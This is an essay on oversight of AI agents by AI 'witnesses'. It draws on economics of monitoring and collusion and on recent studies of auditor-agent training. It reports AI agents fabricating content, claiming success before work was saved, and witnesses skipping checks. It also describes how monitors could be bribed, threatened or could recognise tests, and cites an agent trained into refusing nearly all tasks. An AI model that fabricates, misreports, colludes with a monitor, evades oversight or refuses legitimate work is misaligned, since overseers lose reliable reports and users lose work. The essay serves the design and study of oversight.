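Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson turned this idea into a theory of proof in 1988. In their setting, a prover tries to convince a verifier that can do only modest computation but can ask random questions. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may be lying.

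Suppose someone claims to have colored an enormous map with three colors so that no two neighboring regions match. The verifier can't read the whole map, so it asks about a few regions. A single lying prover can invent colors as it goes, answering red for one region and green for its neighbor. With two provers, the verifier picks a region, asks the first prover for its color, and asks the second about either the same region or a neighbor. Neither prover can adjust its answer to the other's question, so each does best by answering from a map fixed in advance. If their maps differ, they will sometimes give different colors for the same region. If their maps are the same and no valid coloring exists, at least one pair of neighbors must match, and the verifier may ask about that pair.

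On a huge map with only one bad border, a random check is very unlikely to pick it. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund solved this in 1990 by having the provers encode the coloring algebraically, so that a few random checks would very probably detect even one bad border.

Their theorem says exactly how much the second prover adds. With one prover, a limited verifier can check any claim in a class called PSPACE, as Adi Shamir proved in the same period. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With two provers who can't communicate, it can check any claim in NEXP, which includes the coloring of maps so large that only a short program can describe them. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and complexity theorists expect it to be strictly larger. The gain depends on keeping the provers apart. If they could talk during the questioning,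 they could act as one. (In AI debate, by contrast, each side hears the other's arguments.)

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to the valves, because a false account of a delivery can be consistent, while every false coloring of a map fails at least one possible question. An officer could ask one AI session how many crates arrived and another how many valves each crate held. The answers "eight" and "fifty" multiply to 400, but the two sessions could have agreed on them beforehand or taken them from the same false invoice. Separate questioning exposes stories made up on the spot, but the officer still needs the warehouse's record to expose a well-prepared one.

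### Separation enforced by software

*Artificial Organisations*, by William Waites of the University of Southampton, builds access limits into the document-writing system mentioned earlier. The agent, called the Composer, drafts from source material. The Corroborator sends back any draft with an unsupported claim. A draft that passes goes to the Critic, which scores it from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources. If the score is below 85, the draft returns to the Composer, which sees both reviewers' comments.

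The Critic can't see the sources because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it. Human organizations also try to limit what reviewers know, for example by hiding authors' names, but they rely on people to follow the rules. Here the software enforces the limit by giving each AI only certain functions for finding documents. The Critic doesn't have the function for finding source material, so it couldn't consult the sources even if told to.

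This is an advantage over an instruction not to look, but the barrier may have a gap. According to the paper's description of the architecture, the Critic can list feedback documents, including the Corroborator's reports. A report explaining why a claim is unsupported may well quote the source.

Waites ran 474 small writing and document-management tasks through the system in early 2026, all on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. It completed 69% of them, at an average cost of 29 cents each. The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and classified 52% as fabricated, meaning they had at least one unsupported claim. An acceptable draft took 4.3 rounds on average. The Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points, or 79%, on the 98 projects with a full set of scores.

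*Artificial Organisations* does not establish how often the Corroborator missed fabrications or raised false alarms, because nobody independently checked a sample of its verdicts. The paper treats the nearly even split between fabricated and supported documents as a sign that the Corroborator was telling them apart, but tossing a coin for each document would also produce a roughly even split.

The rise in scores is also hard to interpret, because the process stops when a draft reaches 85, which makes final scores high by design. If the Critic's scores vary from one reading to the next, even an unchanged draft could eventually pass.

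A corroborator's verdict depends on the file it receives. When the system was writing about its own memory functions, the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row. Some claims were exaggerated, such as one that described a single event as routine behavior. Others described features that existed in the software but were missing from the documentation. The drafts passed after Waites's project improved the documentation without changing the software. A payment witness would likewise flag a complete delivery if the warehouse forgot to file the second truck's paperwork.

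### From fabrication to refusal

In one of the paper's examples, the Composer was given a task that nobody could have done honestly. It had to summarize the main themes, key authors and conceptual frameworks of a literature review, but the source was a transcript of a partly failed Google Scholar search, containing titles, names and snippets of text.

In the first round, the Composer invented themes and frameworks, and the Corroborator rejected the draft as fabricated. In the second, the Composer admitted that the source didn't fit the task and asked for clarification. The Corroborator rejected this as well, since there was no document to verify. The third draft listed only what the transcript contained. It passed the source check, but the Critic gave it 28 because the task wasn't to write a bibliography. In the fourth round, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives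 for whoever had set the task. The Critic gave this 85. A fifth version, which added ways to prevent such mismatches, got 92.

Repeated rejection clearly changed what the Composer wrote. *Artificial Organisations* attributes the refusal to the division of roles and says nobody had instructed it. That is doubtful, because the Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication, and the instructions shared by all the AIs told them to acknowledge uncertainty instead. The division of roles didn't create the norm, but it may have made the Composer follow an instruction it had at first ignored, which would still be useful.

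The example also doesn't test whether separating the two reviewers helps. The Corroborator stopped the invented themes because it could read the source, and a single reviewer with the same access could have done that. The Critic gave the third draft a low score because of the assignment. A reviewer who could see both the assignment and the transcript might have recognized in the first round that the task was impossible.

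The study had no control condition, so other explanations are possible. Waites did not run the same tasks with one AI in every role, or with reviewers that could read the sources but were told not to. One family of models wrote, checked and scored the work, so the reviewers may have shared the Composer's blind spots, and no outside judge rated the quality. Humans chose the tasks, corrected errors and settled disputes between the AIs. The system was also writing a paper about the virtues of institutional design at the time, and the Critic praised the refusal as an example of such design working. An earlier case without that material had a broadly similar result, which makes it less likely that the paper's subject prompted the refusal but doesn't show what did.

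Waites acknowledges most of these limits and proposes both missing comparisons. Until someone runs them, the 474 tasks show that a system with enforced separation can work cheaply, but not that it works better than one careful reviewer.

### Looking at the result

A witness can inspect what the agent changed, without relying on the agent's account. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a witness, TaskVM, for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. If a user asks the agent to postpone a project briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the announcement to the team must change, but a flight booking must stay as it is. TaskVM records both requirements before the agent starts.

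When the agent reports that it has finished, the witness examines fresh screenshots for evidence that the requested change took place and that the protected items still show the same values. The witness doesn't see the agent's reasoning or instructions.

TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent acting directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. A separate test program with access to the applications' internal data determined which runs had succeeded. The simpler agents often reported success before a web page had saved the change, which is the kind of mistake a fresh screenshot can reveal.

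But a lead of three tasks could easily be chance. Besides having a witness, TaskVM translated each request into explicit fields to change or protect, and it could undo some actions, which the other agents had no built-in way to do. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the agent acting directly. Yang and colleagues did not test TaskVM without its witness, and they can't say how much of that time was spent on checking.

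A screenshot is also evidence only of what the screen shows. Yang and colleagues point out that a booking page with a new date doesn't prove that the airline has processed a refund. The agent and the witness ran on the same model, so both might misread the same page. In the payment example, a screenshot could confirm that the bank had scheduled the right amount, but not that the valves had arrived.

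### Checking one claim at a time

A company can also limit the witness's task. Apodex (2026) does this in Apodex 1.1, a system that divides long research tasks among a team of AI agents. An earlier version already kept its reviewers from seeing the lead agent's conversation. Apodex later decided this was not enough, because a witness that solves the whole problem again can make new mistakes. The lead agent then has two long, conflicting answers and no easy way to choose between them.

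In the newer design, the witness receives one claim, the evidence for it and any requirement that the finished work must meet. It then tries to prove the claim wrong, for example by looking for a counterexample, consulting a different kind of source, or checking a date or formula. If it succeeds, it reports the claim, the contrary evidence and the repair needed, so the lead agent can reopen only that part of the work.

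This makes sense for the valves, because the claim "the delivery record shows that 400 valves arrived" is much easier to test than "this payment is correct". To test it, the witness needs only the record, and the officer can understand the witness's objection in a few seconds.

Apodex's results don't show how much the narrow task helps. The full team outscored a single agent on a financial research benchmark (54.3 to 48.7) and on scientific research problems (63.3% to 55.0%), but it also divided up the work, searched in parallel and used more computing. Apodex did not compare narrow checks with broad ones or run the team without its witnesses.

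A narrow check can still miss errors, because somebody has to choose which claims to test. In Apodex 1.1, the lead agent directs extra scrutiny to claims that look weak, disputed or important to the conclusion, so an error that the agent is confident about may never reach a witness. A witness that receives only the quantity also won't notice that the supplier has billed twice. The finance officer could reduce this risk by requiring the witness to test certain claims for every payment, such as the quantity and the account number, and having a program pick a few others at random.

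## Who checks the witness?

If a company needs a witness because its AI agent might be careless or dishonest, it has much the same reason to doubt the witness. The witness could report "no fault found" on every payment without checking the delivery records. If 10% of payments were faulty, it would still be right nine times out of ten, and the finance officer might not notice for months. Hiring a second witness to watch the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to watch the second.

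The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked in 1972 who would monitor the monitor, and proposed making the monitor the owner of the business. An owner keeps whatever remains after paying the workers, so loses money when they slack off. But if only the owner can observe the work and decide whether a worker has earned a wage, the owner can avoid paying it by reporting that the worker did badly. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for the quality of the monitoring, even when nobody else can see what the monitor saw.

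### Secret tests

Rahman starts with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to check the till herself and hires Bob to compare it with the bills every night. If she pays Bob a bonus for each mismatch, he'll report one every night without opening the till, and if she pays him for finding none, he'll never report one. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but he has no reason to count the money either.

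Ann therefore takes money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

The size of the wage matters. Say that counting the till costs Bob $1 worth of effort and that Ann takes money one night in ten. If Bob never counts and always reports "no mismatch", he is right 90% of the time. Counting raises this to 100%, so a wage has to be at least $10 before the extra 10% covers his effort. Ann can do better by paying different amounts for the two correct reports. Rahman works out the payments for a similar pair, a worker called Friday, whom the owner sometimes secretly tells to shirk, and a monitor called Robinson. If μ is the share of nights without a test, the payments are:

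correct "no mismatch" = 1/μ = $1.11

correct "mismatch" = 1/(1 − μ) = $10

Under this scheme, Bob earns an average of $1 a night if he always guesses "no mismatch" or always guesses "mismatch". If he counts, he earns $2, or $1 after his effort. That is no better than guessing, so a few cents more would persuade him to count. Ann pays about $2 a night on average instead of $10. If she tested Bob only one night in a hundred, the average would stay at $2, but she would have to pay him $100 for each discovery.

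Planting a faulty payment can expose a witness that flags payments without reading them, because the finance officer knows the right answer for that particular payment. Comparing the witness's overall figures with the expected ones can't do this. If the officer knows that about 10% of payments are faulty and expects the witness to flag about 10%, the witness can flag every tenth payment without reading anything.

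Secret tests were common long before anyone worked out the theory. Rahman's examples include employers adding images of bombs to the X-ray screens of airport security staff, and investigators dropping wallets of marked money near police officers. When Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, pays people to judge image quality, it includes some images whose quality is already known. The finance officer could plant an invoice for 400 valves beside a delivery record for 340, and make sure the bank never receives the payment.

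A test doesn't have to do damage, either. Telling a worker to shirk reduces the owner's output, but Rahman notes that the worker could instead do something harmless, such as changing the color of his socks, and the monitor would have to report the color. Similarly, if the witness had to report a code word placed in the delivery record, a correct report would show that it had opened the record, but not that it had compared the quantities.

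This contract also deals with the endless chain of monitors. If one of Bob's shortcuts would change his reports in some situation that Ann can create, she can create that situation and withhold his pay when his report is wrong. If a shortcut never changes his reports, whatever anyone else does, it is as good as counting. For example, Bob might weigh the coins and always get the right total. He might then find a shortcut to the weighing, but the same reasoning applies to that shortcut. The chain ends because he has only finitely many ways to do the job.

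### When the tests fail

Paying a monitor can't make it report something it can't see. In one of Rahman's variations, Friday can play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson, so no scheme can get Friday to work. A witness that reads only delivery records will miss a fraudster's account number no matter how much the company pays for discoveries.

The smaller the prizes the principal can afford, the more frequent the tests have to be. If Ann can't pay more than $5 for a discovery, she has to take money at least one night in five. If she never takes any, Bob has no reason to count.

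The restaurant story leaves out a problem caused by real faults. When a waiter steals from the till on a night without a test, Bob finds a mismatch but loses his pay if he reports it. If both reports paid the same, he would report mismatches only if Ann had planted more than half of them. With payments of $1.11 and $10, that threshold falls to a tenth. The finance officer can avoid the problem by investigating each flag and rewarding the witness for real faults as well as planted ones.

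It also matters who runs the tests. Robinson can't set his own trick questions. If Friday sets them, he can avoid paying Robinson's wage by ignoring his own secret instruction. Even Ann could avoid paying Bob by falsely claiming afterwards that she had taken money. Rahman assumes that the secret instructions can be verified. Ann could make hers verifiable by leaving a sealed note with someone else before each count.

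Finally, the worker and the monitor must not share what they know. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, Robinson can give the right report without looking. Rahman offers a version of the contract that gives Friday no reason to tell Robinson for free, but it can't stop Robinson from paying him for the information. The scheme therefore depends on the agent and the witness not colluding.

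### Buying the witness's silence

Any two of the three actors can collude at the expense of the third, and economists have studied collusion between agent and witness most closely. Tirole argues that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information they pass on. In his 1986 model, a worker's task may be easy or hard. The worker knows which, but the owner sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the task's difficulty, which he can hide but not forge. A worker with an easy task can collect the pay for a hard one, so he has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide proof that the task was easy.

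Suppose an AI company charges $1,000 to process a month's invoices if they are difficult and $600 if they are routine, and its customer can't tell the difference. An outside auditor finds proof that this month's invoices were routine. Reporting it would cost the AI company $400. If the customer pays the auditor $100 for such a report, any bribe between $100 and $400 would leave both the auditor and the AI company better off than an honest report would. A bribe of $250, for example, would leave each $150 better off. A reward of $400 or more would prevent this, because the AI company would have to pay more than it saves to outbid the customer.

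The reward must therefore exceed what silence is worth to the agent, not what the auditor's time is worth. (If only 80 cents of each dollar reaches the auditor because the bribe must be kept secret, $320 is enough.) The whole saving then goes to the auditor, but the customer may recover it through a lower fixed fee. If proof turns up in one month out of four, the auditor can expect $100 a month in rewards and might accept a fee that is $100 lower. An auditor who dislikes irregular income will want something extra for the risk. The customer could also make silence worth less to the agent by narrowing the gap between the two prices, though the agent might then work less carefully in difficult months.

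The AI company might also pay the auditor before there is any proof to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a worker who pays the supervisor to stop looking. It finds that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

### Keeping the witness's price secret

A bribe is easier to arrange if the agent knows what the witness stands to lose. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows how much a principal can save by hiding that information. Suppose a contractor can gain $400 by overbilling but pays a $1,000 penalty if an inspector reports it. The inspector receives a bonus, but loses it if the company discovers that the report was false. The company discovers half of false reports.

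If every inspector has the same bonus, the company has to set it at $800. Lying then costs an inspector $400 on average, so the necessary bribe uses up the contractor's gain. Now suppose that 40% of inspectors have a bonus of $800 and the rest have none, and that the contractor can't tell them apart. A bribe of just over $400 still works on everyone but uses up the gain. A tiny bribe works on the 60% without a bonus, and the contractor keeps $400. But the other 40% refuse and report him, and he loses $600 (the penalty minus his gain). He gains nothing on average, so overbilling doesn't pay. The average bonus has fallen from $800 to $320, and with the best possible spread of bonuses it would be $187.

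For this to work, the company has to stick to its mixture of bonuses, even though it would save money by quietly giving everyone the low one. Ortner and Chassang suggest fixing the total budget first, which removes that temptation. Inspectors must also be unable to prove to the contractor what their bonus is. Simply telling the contractor doesn't matter much, because an inspector with no bonus has good reason to claim a large one and ask for a larger bribe.

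Whether unequal bonuses reduce bribery also depends, less obviously, on how reluctant inspectors already are to take bribes, out of conscience or fear. Suppose a certain bribe would corrupt 50% of inspectors if they all had the same bonus. If it would corrupt 55% of those with a smaller bonus and 30% of those with a larger one, giving half the inspectors each bonus lowers the average to 42.5%. If the figures are 70% and 40%, the average rises to 55% and the company should keep the bonuses equal. Few companies know these figures in advance.

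Ortner and Chassang offer a way for a company that already pays varied bonuses to improve the mixture. The company can see how often inspectors at each bonus level report wrongdoing. It should then shift a little toward the mixture that would produce more reports if contractors behaved as they do now. With contractors' behavior held fixed, more reports mean that fewer inspectors accept the going bribe. Comparing total reports before and after a policy change is much less reliable, since the total also depends on how many contractors cheat.

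Employees may resent a lottery over pay, but the company can get a similar effect by varying how closely it checks inspectors' reports, which doesn't affect an honest inspector's income. Undercover work has this effect too. In New York's Operation Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

### Protecting a witness from threats

An agent may find it cheaper to threaten the witness than to bribe them, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study a principal who relies on a witness's unverifiable reports, and an agent who sees whether the principal steps in but not what the witness reported. If the principal steps in after every report and at no other time, the agent can tell when the witness has reported and punish them for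 it.

Their numerical example can be set in a warehouse. A purchasing manager runs the AI agent that proposes payments, and a clerk can see whether he uses it to steal. The manager gains 5 from stealing and loses 10 if he is guilty and investigated. The clerk gains 4 from an investigation of a guilty manager if she reported him, and 1 if she kept quiet. The manager can threaten to make her life miserable after any investigation, but he loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to her, perhaps because harming her attracts attention.

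Suppose first that the finance officer investigates every report and nothing else. The manager threatens the clerk with harm slightly greater than 4. She would lose more than she gained by reporting him, so she keeps quiet. With no report to investigate, the officer does nothing, and the manager keeps the 5 without having to punish anyone.

Now suppose the officer investigates half of the reported cases and about 5.2% of the unreported ones, chosen at random. If the manager steals and the clerk reports him, he gains 5 and loses 10 half the time, so on average he gains nothing. To silence her, he would have to threaten harm of about 4.35, and he would lose 87 if he carried out the threat. But her silence no longer rules out an investigation. He would still face one 5.2% of the time, and would then lose 97, 10 from the investigation and 87 from carrying out his threat. His average loss would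 be about 5, which cancels his gain from stealing. If the officer investigated only 1% of unreported cases, the manager could steal, silence the clerk and still gain about 4 on average.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel have some reports ignored so that an investigation is weaker evidence that the clerk spoke up. In this example, ignoring half of them hardly matters. If the officer investigates every report, the necessary investigation rate for unreported cases rises only from 5.2% to about 5.4%. Most companies would probably accept that rather than explain why they ignored a warning. The clerk still needs the random investigations, however.

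The checks that protect the witness also let the officer estimate its miss rate. In the payment example, the officer would check 5% of the 8,750 payments that the witness passed, or about 440, and should find around ten faulty ones.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel give one suggestive case from practice. The UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which examined the accounts of public companies, used to investigate only after a credible complaint. Between 2004 and 2005 it began to review a number of companies every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. One possible reason is that a company's own auditors could now complain without being the only suspects, though Chassang and Padró i Miquel acknowledge that there are others.

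When threats are possible, silence may mean that nobody is stealing or that nobody dares to report it. The officer can learn more by raising both investigation rates in the same proportion, for example from 20% and 2% to 40% and 4%. In the model, the clerk's willingness to report a given manager then changes only if the manager's conduct does. If the share of cases with a report moves by 20 percentage points, theft must have fallen by at least that much.

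The officer can build the protection into the reporting form. The clerk would choose privately between two buttons, one that starts an investigation half the time and one that starts it 5.2% of the time. The form records only whether an investigation starts, so even someone with access to the records couldn't tell which button she pressed.

### A principal who would rather not know

So far we have assumed that the principal wants the truth. But the finance officer's manager may judge the officer by how quickly suppliers are paid, and the AI agent speeds up payments while the witness delays them. The officer and the agent then share an interest in a witness that raises fewer objections, and the company's owners bear any resulting loss.

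NASA seems to have had a similar relationship with a contractor. According to Marinovic and Szydlowski, problems with the component that caused the Challenger disaster had been known for nine years, and NASA kept shifting its standards instead of censuring the contractor responsible. They also describe how, under weak monitoring, an agent who repeatedly gets away with something concludes that the monitor is ineffective and tries more.

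Dismissal is the most visible way to silence a witness, and cutting its budget is less conspicuous. Suppose a cut leaves the payment witness able to check only half of the payments, and the rest go through unchecked. It still catches 80% of the faults in the payments it checks, but the number of faults that get through rises from 200 to 600 in every 1,000. Its record looks unchanged unless its reports also list what it didn't check, as Sion and April require.

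The officer can also choose a lenient witness from the start, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose that in a trial, one witness flags 1,250 payments out of 10,000 and another flags 600. The second may be missing half of the faults, but the officer might prefer it because it looks more precise and is easier for everyone in the office to work with. The temptation is stronger when the party under inspection chooses and pays the inspector, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did with their environmental auditors.

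Planted faults help here too. If both witnesses receive the same 100 planted invoices and one catches 80 while the other catches 40, the officer can no longer dismiss the stricter one as a nuisance. But the officer shouldn't plant the faults or keep the results. An internal audit team that reports to the board could run the tests, set the witness's budget and require a written reason for replacing it.

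*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends a similar separation for AI, in which the team that tunes agents for performance does not control the thresholds for detecting misconduct or triggering penalties. It also suggests rotating overseers, as regulators do to keep their staff from adopting an industry's way of thinking. But a company that changes witnesses every few months can get rid of an inconvenient one without giving a reason.

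### Needless refusals

The principal and the witness can also both benefit at the agent's expense. People will blame both the officer and the witness if a fraudulent payment goes through, but if a sound payment waits for a week, the supplier suffers and probably blames the AI. Refusals can therefore rise without any agreement between the officer and the witness. An outside company that provides the agent may then lose fees for work it did properly, and the owners lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

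Rewards for reporting faults can encourage false accusations. Suppose an auditor earns $100 per case, and the customer discovers one false accusation in five and then withholds all payment. With a bonus of $25 for each reported fault, inventing a fault earns the auditor $125 four times out of five, or $100 on average, the same as an honest "no fault found". Any larger bonus makes false accusations profitable. But preventing bribery in the earlier example took a reward of at least $400, and the customer would have to discover at least 80% of false accusations to keep a reward that large from encouraging them. This problem doesn't arise in Tirole's model because the supervisor can't forge evidence. The more a witness's report depends on opinion, the riskier it is for a principal to use large rewards to prevent bribery.

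An auditor who can make a false accusation can also demand money not to make it. Ortner and Chassang extend their model to extortion and find that random bonuses may still reduce the cost of corruption.

Extra investigations can also encourage wrongdoing. In another of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, a guilty manager loses 10 if investigated and an innocent one loses 4.5. Suppose the officer investigates 60% of reported cases, and the clerk reports theft honestly. A manager who steals gains 5 and loses 6 on average, so he ends up 1 worse off. If the officer also investigates 10% of unreported cases, an honest manager loses 0.45 on average, so honesty is still the better choice. At 30%, the honest manager loses 1.35, and stealing becomes the better choice. The random checks that protect the clerk must therefore do little harm to people who have done nothing wrong. Some witnesses also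 enjoy seeing an honest person investigated, and protection makes it easier for them to lie.

Ann's contract with Bob partly remedies this, because it also pays him for a correct "no mismatch". The audit team could plant payments that look odd but are sound, such as one for a delivery split between two trucks, and count it as an error when the witness flags one. The team could also record how many refusals were needless and charge the officer's department for the delay.

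### What carries over to AI

Most of these results concern people who want money and fear punishment. A company that runs an AI witness can respond to fees and penalties like any other business, but "incentive" may not be the right word for what drives a model's behavior. Idowu and colleagues sort human defenses against collusion into five groups (penalties, rewards for whistleblowers, monitoring and audits, market rules, and governance) and look for an AI counterpart to each. Most of the collusion they discuss is between agents that compete or work side by side, such as pricing programs, so their proposals would have to be extended to cover an agent and its witness.

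Penalties have some experimental support. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement. When the researchers changed the learning rule to penalize prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and came close to zero when it was large. The penalty worked because it changed what the programs learned. Penalties are harder to apply after deployment, because a developer can copy, slightly alter or restart a model, and the new version has no record. It may also be impossible to tell which model, or which part of its training, produced the bad result.

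Rewards for whistleblowers are harder to apply to AI agents. Idowu and colleagues propose agents whose only task is to report collusion, and bounties for ordinary agents that report their peers. But they warn that agents could learn to file false reports, punish those that report them, or take turns colluding and confessing for the reward. Goel and colleagues found that models can favor others that resemble them without any exchange of favors. A reward for breaking an agreement can't help in such cases, because the models never made one.

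Secret tests and random checks are useful whatever anyone's motives are. Even if the possibility of a test doesn't change how an AI witness behaves, the officer learns from the result how many faults it misses and can retrain or replace it. Tests are also easy to run in large numbers. They stop being useful if the witness can recognize them, so a planted invoice should look like the real ones and arrive at an unpredictable time. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

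Mixing models from different developers may make collusion harder. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which larger and more varied groups of language models colluded less. They also warn of over-deterrence, in which agents become so cautious that they avoid even legitimate cooperation.

Another protection is to ensure that whenever a guilty pair causes harm, a third party could have stopped them. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) formalizes this idea for sequential decisions. It defines a party as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, that party had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. An arrangement has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible parties.

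In their example, six factories take turns dumping one load of pollutant each. There are three lakes, each factory can reach two of them, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. If one AI system decides for all six factories, only that system could have prevented the deaths. If instead one system decides for the first three factories and another for the last three, the first can put one load in each lake. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can get more than three loads. The second system can protect the fish in the same way. If any fish die, each system could have prevented it, so the arrangement has two-oversight.

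Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, k parties are enough to achieve it, and they give an efficient method for dividing the decisions. The factories would therefore not need a third AI system for two-oversight. They also point out that (k + 1)-oversight defends against k colluding parties, because at least one party outside the plot could always have stopped it.

The payment system already has two-oversight by this definition. The AI agent can avoid a bad payment by not proposing it, and the officer can refuse it. A witness that only reports doesn't raise the number, since it can't stop a payment. Giving it a veto would raise the number to three and guard against collusion between any two of them, but every false alarm would block a sound payment, and the officer could no longer overrule the witness. The definition also assumes that each party knows the state of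 affairs when its turn comes, so the officer's power to refuse still depends on an honest report from the witness.

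## What happens when agent and witness are trained against each other?

A developer can reward an AI model through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model produces and then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A developer can train an agent and a witness together this way. The agent loses points when the witness catches a fault, and the witness gains points when its reports prove correct. Each adapts to the other, so a reward that improves one may make the other worse.

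### The inspection game

Economists model an inspector and a possible cheat as players in an "inspection game". *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to an agent (the "solver") and a witness (the "auditor"). The human principal chooses the rewards for both.

In the payment example, the AI agent proposes a payment, and the witness either lets it pass or audits it by asking the warehouse to recount the goods. Assume for now that a recount always shows whether the payment was sound. In the basic model, the witness decides only how often to audit and has no clue about the particular payment. The principal's choices and the agent's temptation come down to these quantities:

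| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Agent's reward if an audit finds its work sound, or if there is no audit | r_A − r_M = 1 |
| r_M | Agent's lower reward if an audit finds a fault | (see above) |
| Ω | Agent's extra gain from faulty work, audited or not | 0.3 |
| r_catch | Witness's reward for an audit that finds a fault | 1 |
| r_fp | Witness's penalty for auditing sound work | 0.5 |
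| r_audit | Witness's cost for any audit | 0.1 |

The gain Ω may come from earlier training. If human raters preferred a confident guess to "I don't know", the model will already tend to guess.

A faulty payment gains the agent Ω, but an audit then costs it r_A − r_M. Sound work therefore scores higher only if the audit rate times r_A − r_M is greater than Ω. The two options score the same when

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

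For the witness, suppose a share s of payments is sound. An audit then earns it (1 − s) × r_catch − s × r_fp − r_audit on average. This is zero, so that auditing and not auditing score the same, when

sound share = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

With the example values, the witness audits 30% of payments (0.3 / 1), and 60% of payments are sound (0.9 / 1.5). This is the game's only equilibrium, a state in which neither player can score higher by changing its behavior alone.

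If the principal doubles the penalty gap, r_A − r_M, to 2, the audit rate halves to 15%, but the sound share stays at 60%. The heavier penalty makes the agent more careful at first. But if the sound share rises to 70%, the witness loses an average of 0.15 points per audit, so training makes it audit less. Audits become rarer until faulty work again earns the agent more than sound work, which now happens only when the audit rate is below 15%. The principal ends up worse informed, because the share of payments that are faulty and escape an audit rises from 28% to 34%.

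This decades-old result is called the paradox of penalties. According to Agarwal and colleagues, heavier punishment reduced inspection in laboratory experiments with people, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the punishment more than predicted.

In the model, a principal who wants more sound work has to change the witness's rewards. Doubling r_catch, the reward for a catch, raises the share of sound work to 76%. Doubling r_fp, the penalty for a false alarm, lowers it to 45%, so punishing the witness more heavily for false alarms can make the agent's work worse.

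A very large r_catch is risky when audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns one sound payment in five, and the witness earns r_catch for every condemnation, right or wrong. With the other values unchanged, any r_catch above 2.5 makes it worthwhile for the witness to audit every payment, even if all of them are sound. Mistakes also raise the audit rate needed to deter the agent, from 30% to 43% if audits condemn 90% of faulty payments and 20% of sound ones.

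The principal would prefer sound payments and no audits. Fixed rewards can't sustain this, because the agent gains from faulty work when nobody checks. Two learning models may not settle at the equilibrium either, since each keeps adjusting to the other and the rates of faulty work and audits can cycle. Because the models change gradually, Agarwal and colleagues use a program, the controller, to adjust the rewards during training so that the pair stays close to sound work with few audits.

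### A test on programming tasks

The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, one as the agent and one as the witness. The agent either writes a Python program or declines the task. The witness reads the program and either writes one test that should expose a bug or declines. The benchmark's own tests then establish whether the program was correct.

The principal's preferences were a list of values: 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a wrong one that the witness caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that the witness missed. The models were trained on rewards chosen by the controller, not directly on these values. In each of 80 rounds, the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, used it to train the agent and then the witness, and measured the resulting value on other tasks. It gradually favored the sets that had done well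 recently, while still trying the others.

Agarwal and colleagues call a wrong program a hallucination and count it as a share of all attempts, including those where the agent declined. These are the results on 200 tasks kept out of training:

| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Agent and witness, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Agent and witness, default rewards throughout | 59.8% |
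| Agent and witness, rewards of only 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Agent alone | 62.2% |

Changing the rewards cut wrong programs by 52% relative to the default rewards, which were the best of the fixed alternatives. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate of wrong programs was 56.75%, compared with 84% for the pair trained on rewards of 0 or 1. This is a 32% reduction, but the baseline differs from that of the 52% figure.

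In the run with default rewards, Agarwal and colleagues found partway through that the witness was declining to test 99.7% of the time. They attribute this to the inspection game, in which checking earns less as correct programs become more common. But about 60% of the agent's attempts on the held-out tasks were still wrong, so the rewards probably mattered at least as much. The witness lost no points for declining to test a wrong program, but it lost 0.15 for a test that missed the bug, 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. When the witness declined to test, a wrong program earned the agent 0.1, the same as if the agent itself had declined, so the agent lost nothing by guessing.

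Rewarding an agent for declining creates the opposite danger. In a separate run, Agarwal and colleagues trained the agent alone and gave it 0.1 for declining and nothing for a wrong program. It then declined 97.5% of the held-out tasks and all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks. Only 1% of its attempts on the held-out tasks were wrong, but it was useless. (The agent trained alone in the table earned nothing for declining and didn't collapse in this way.)

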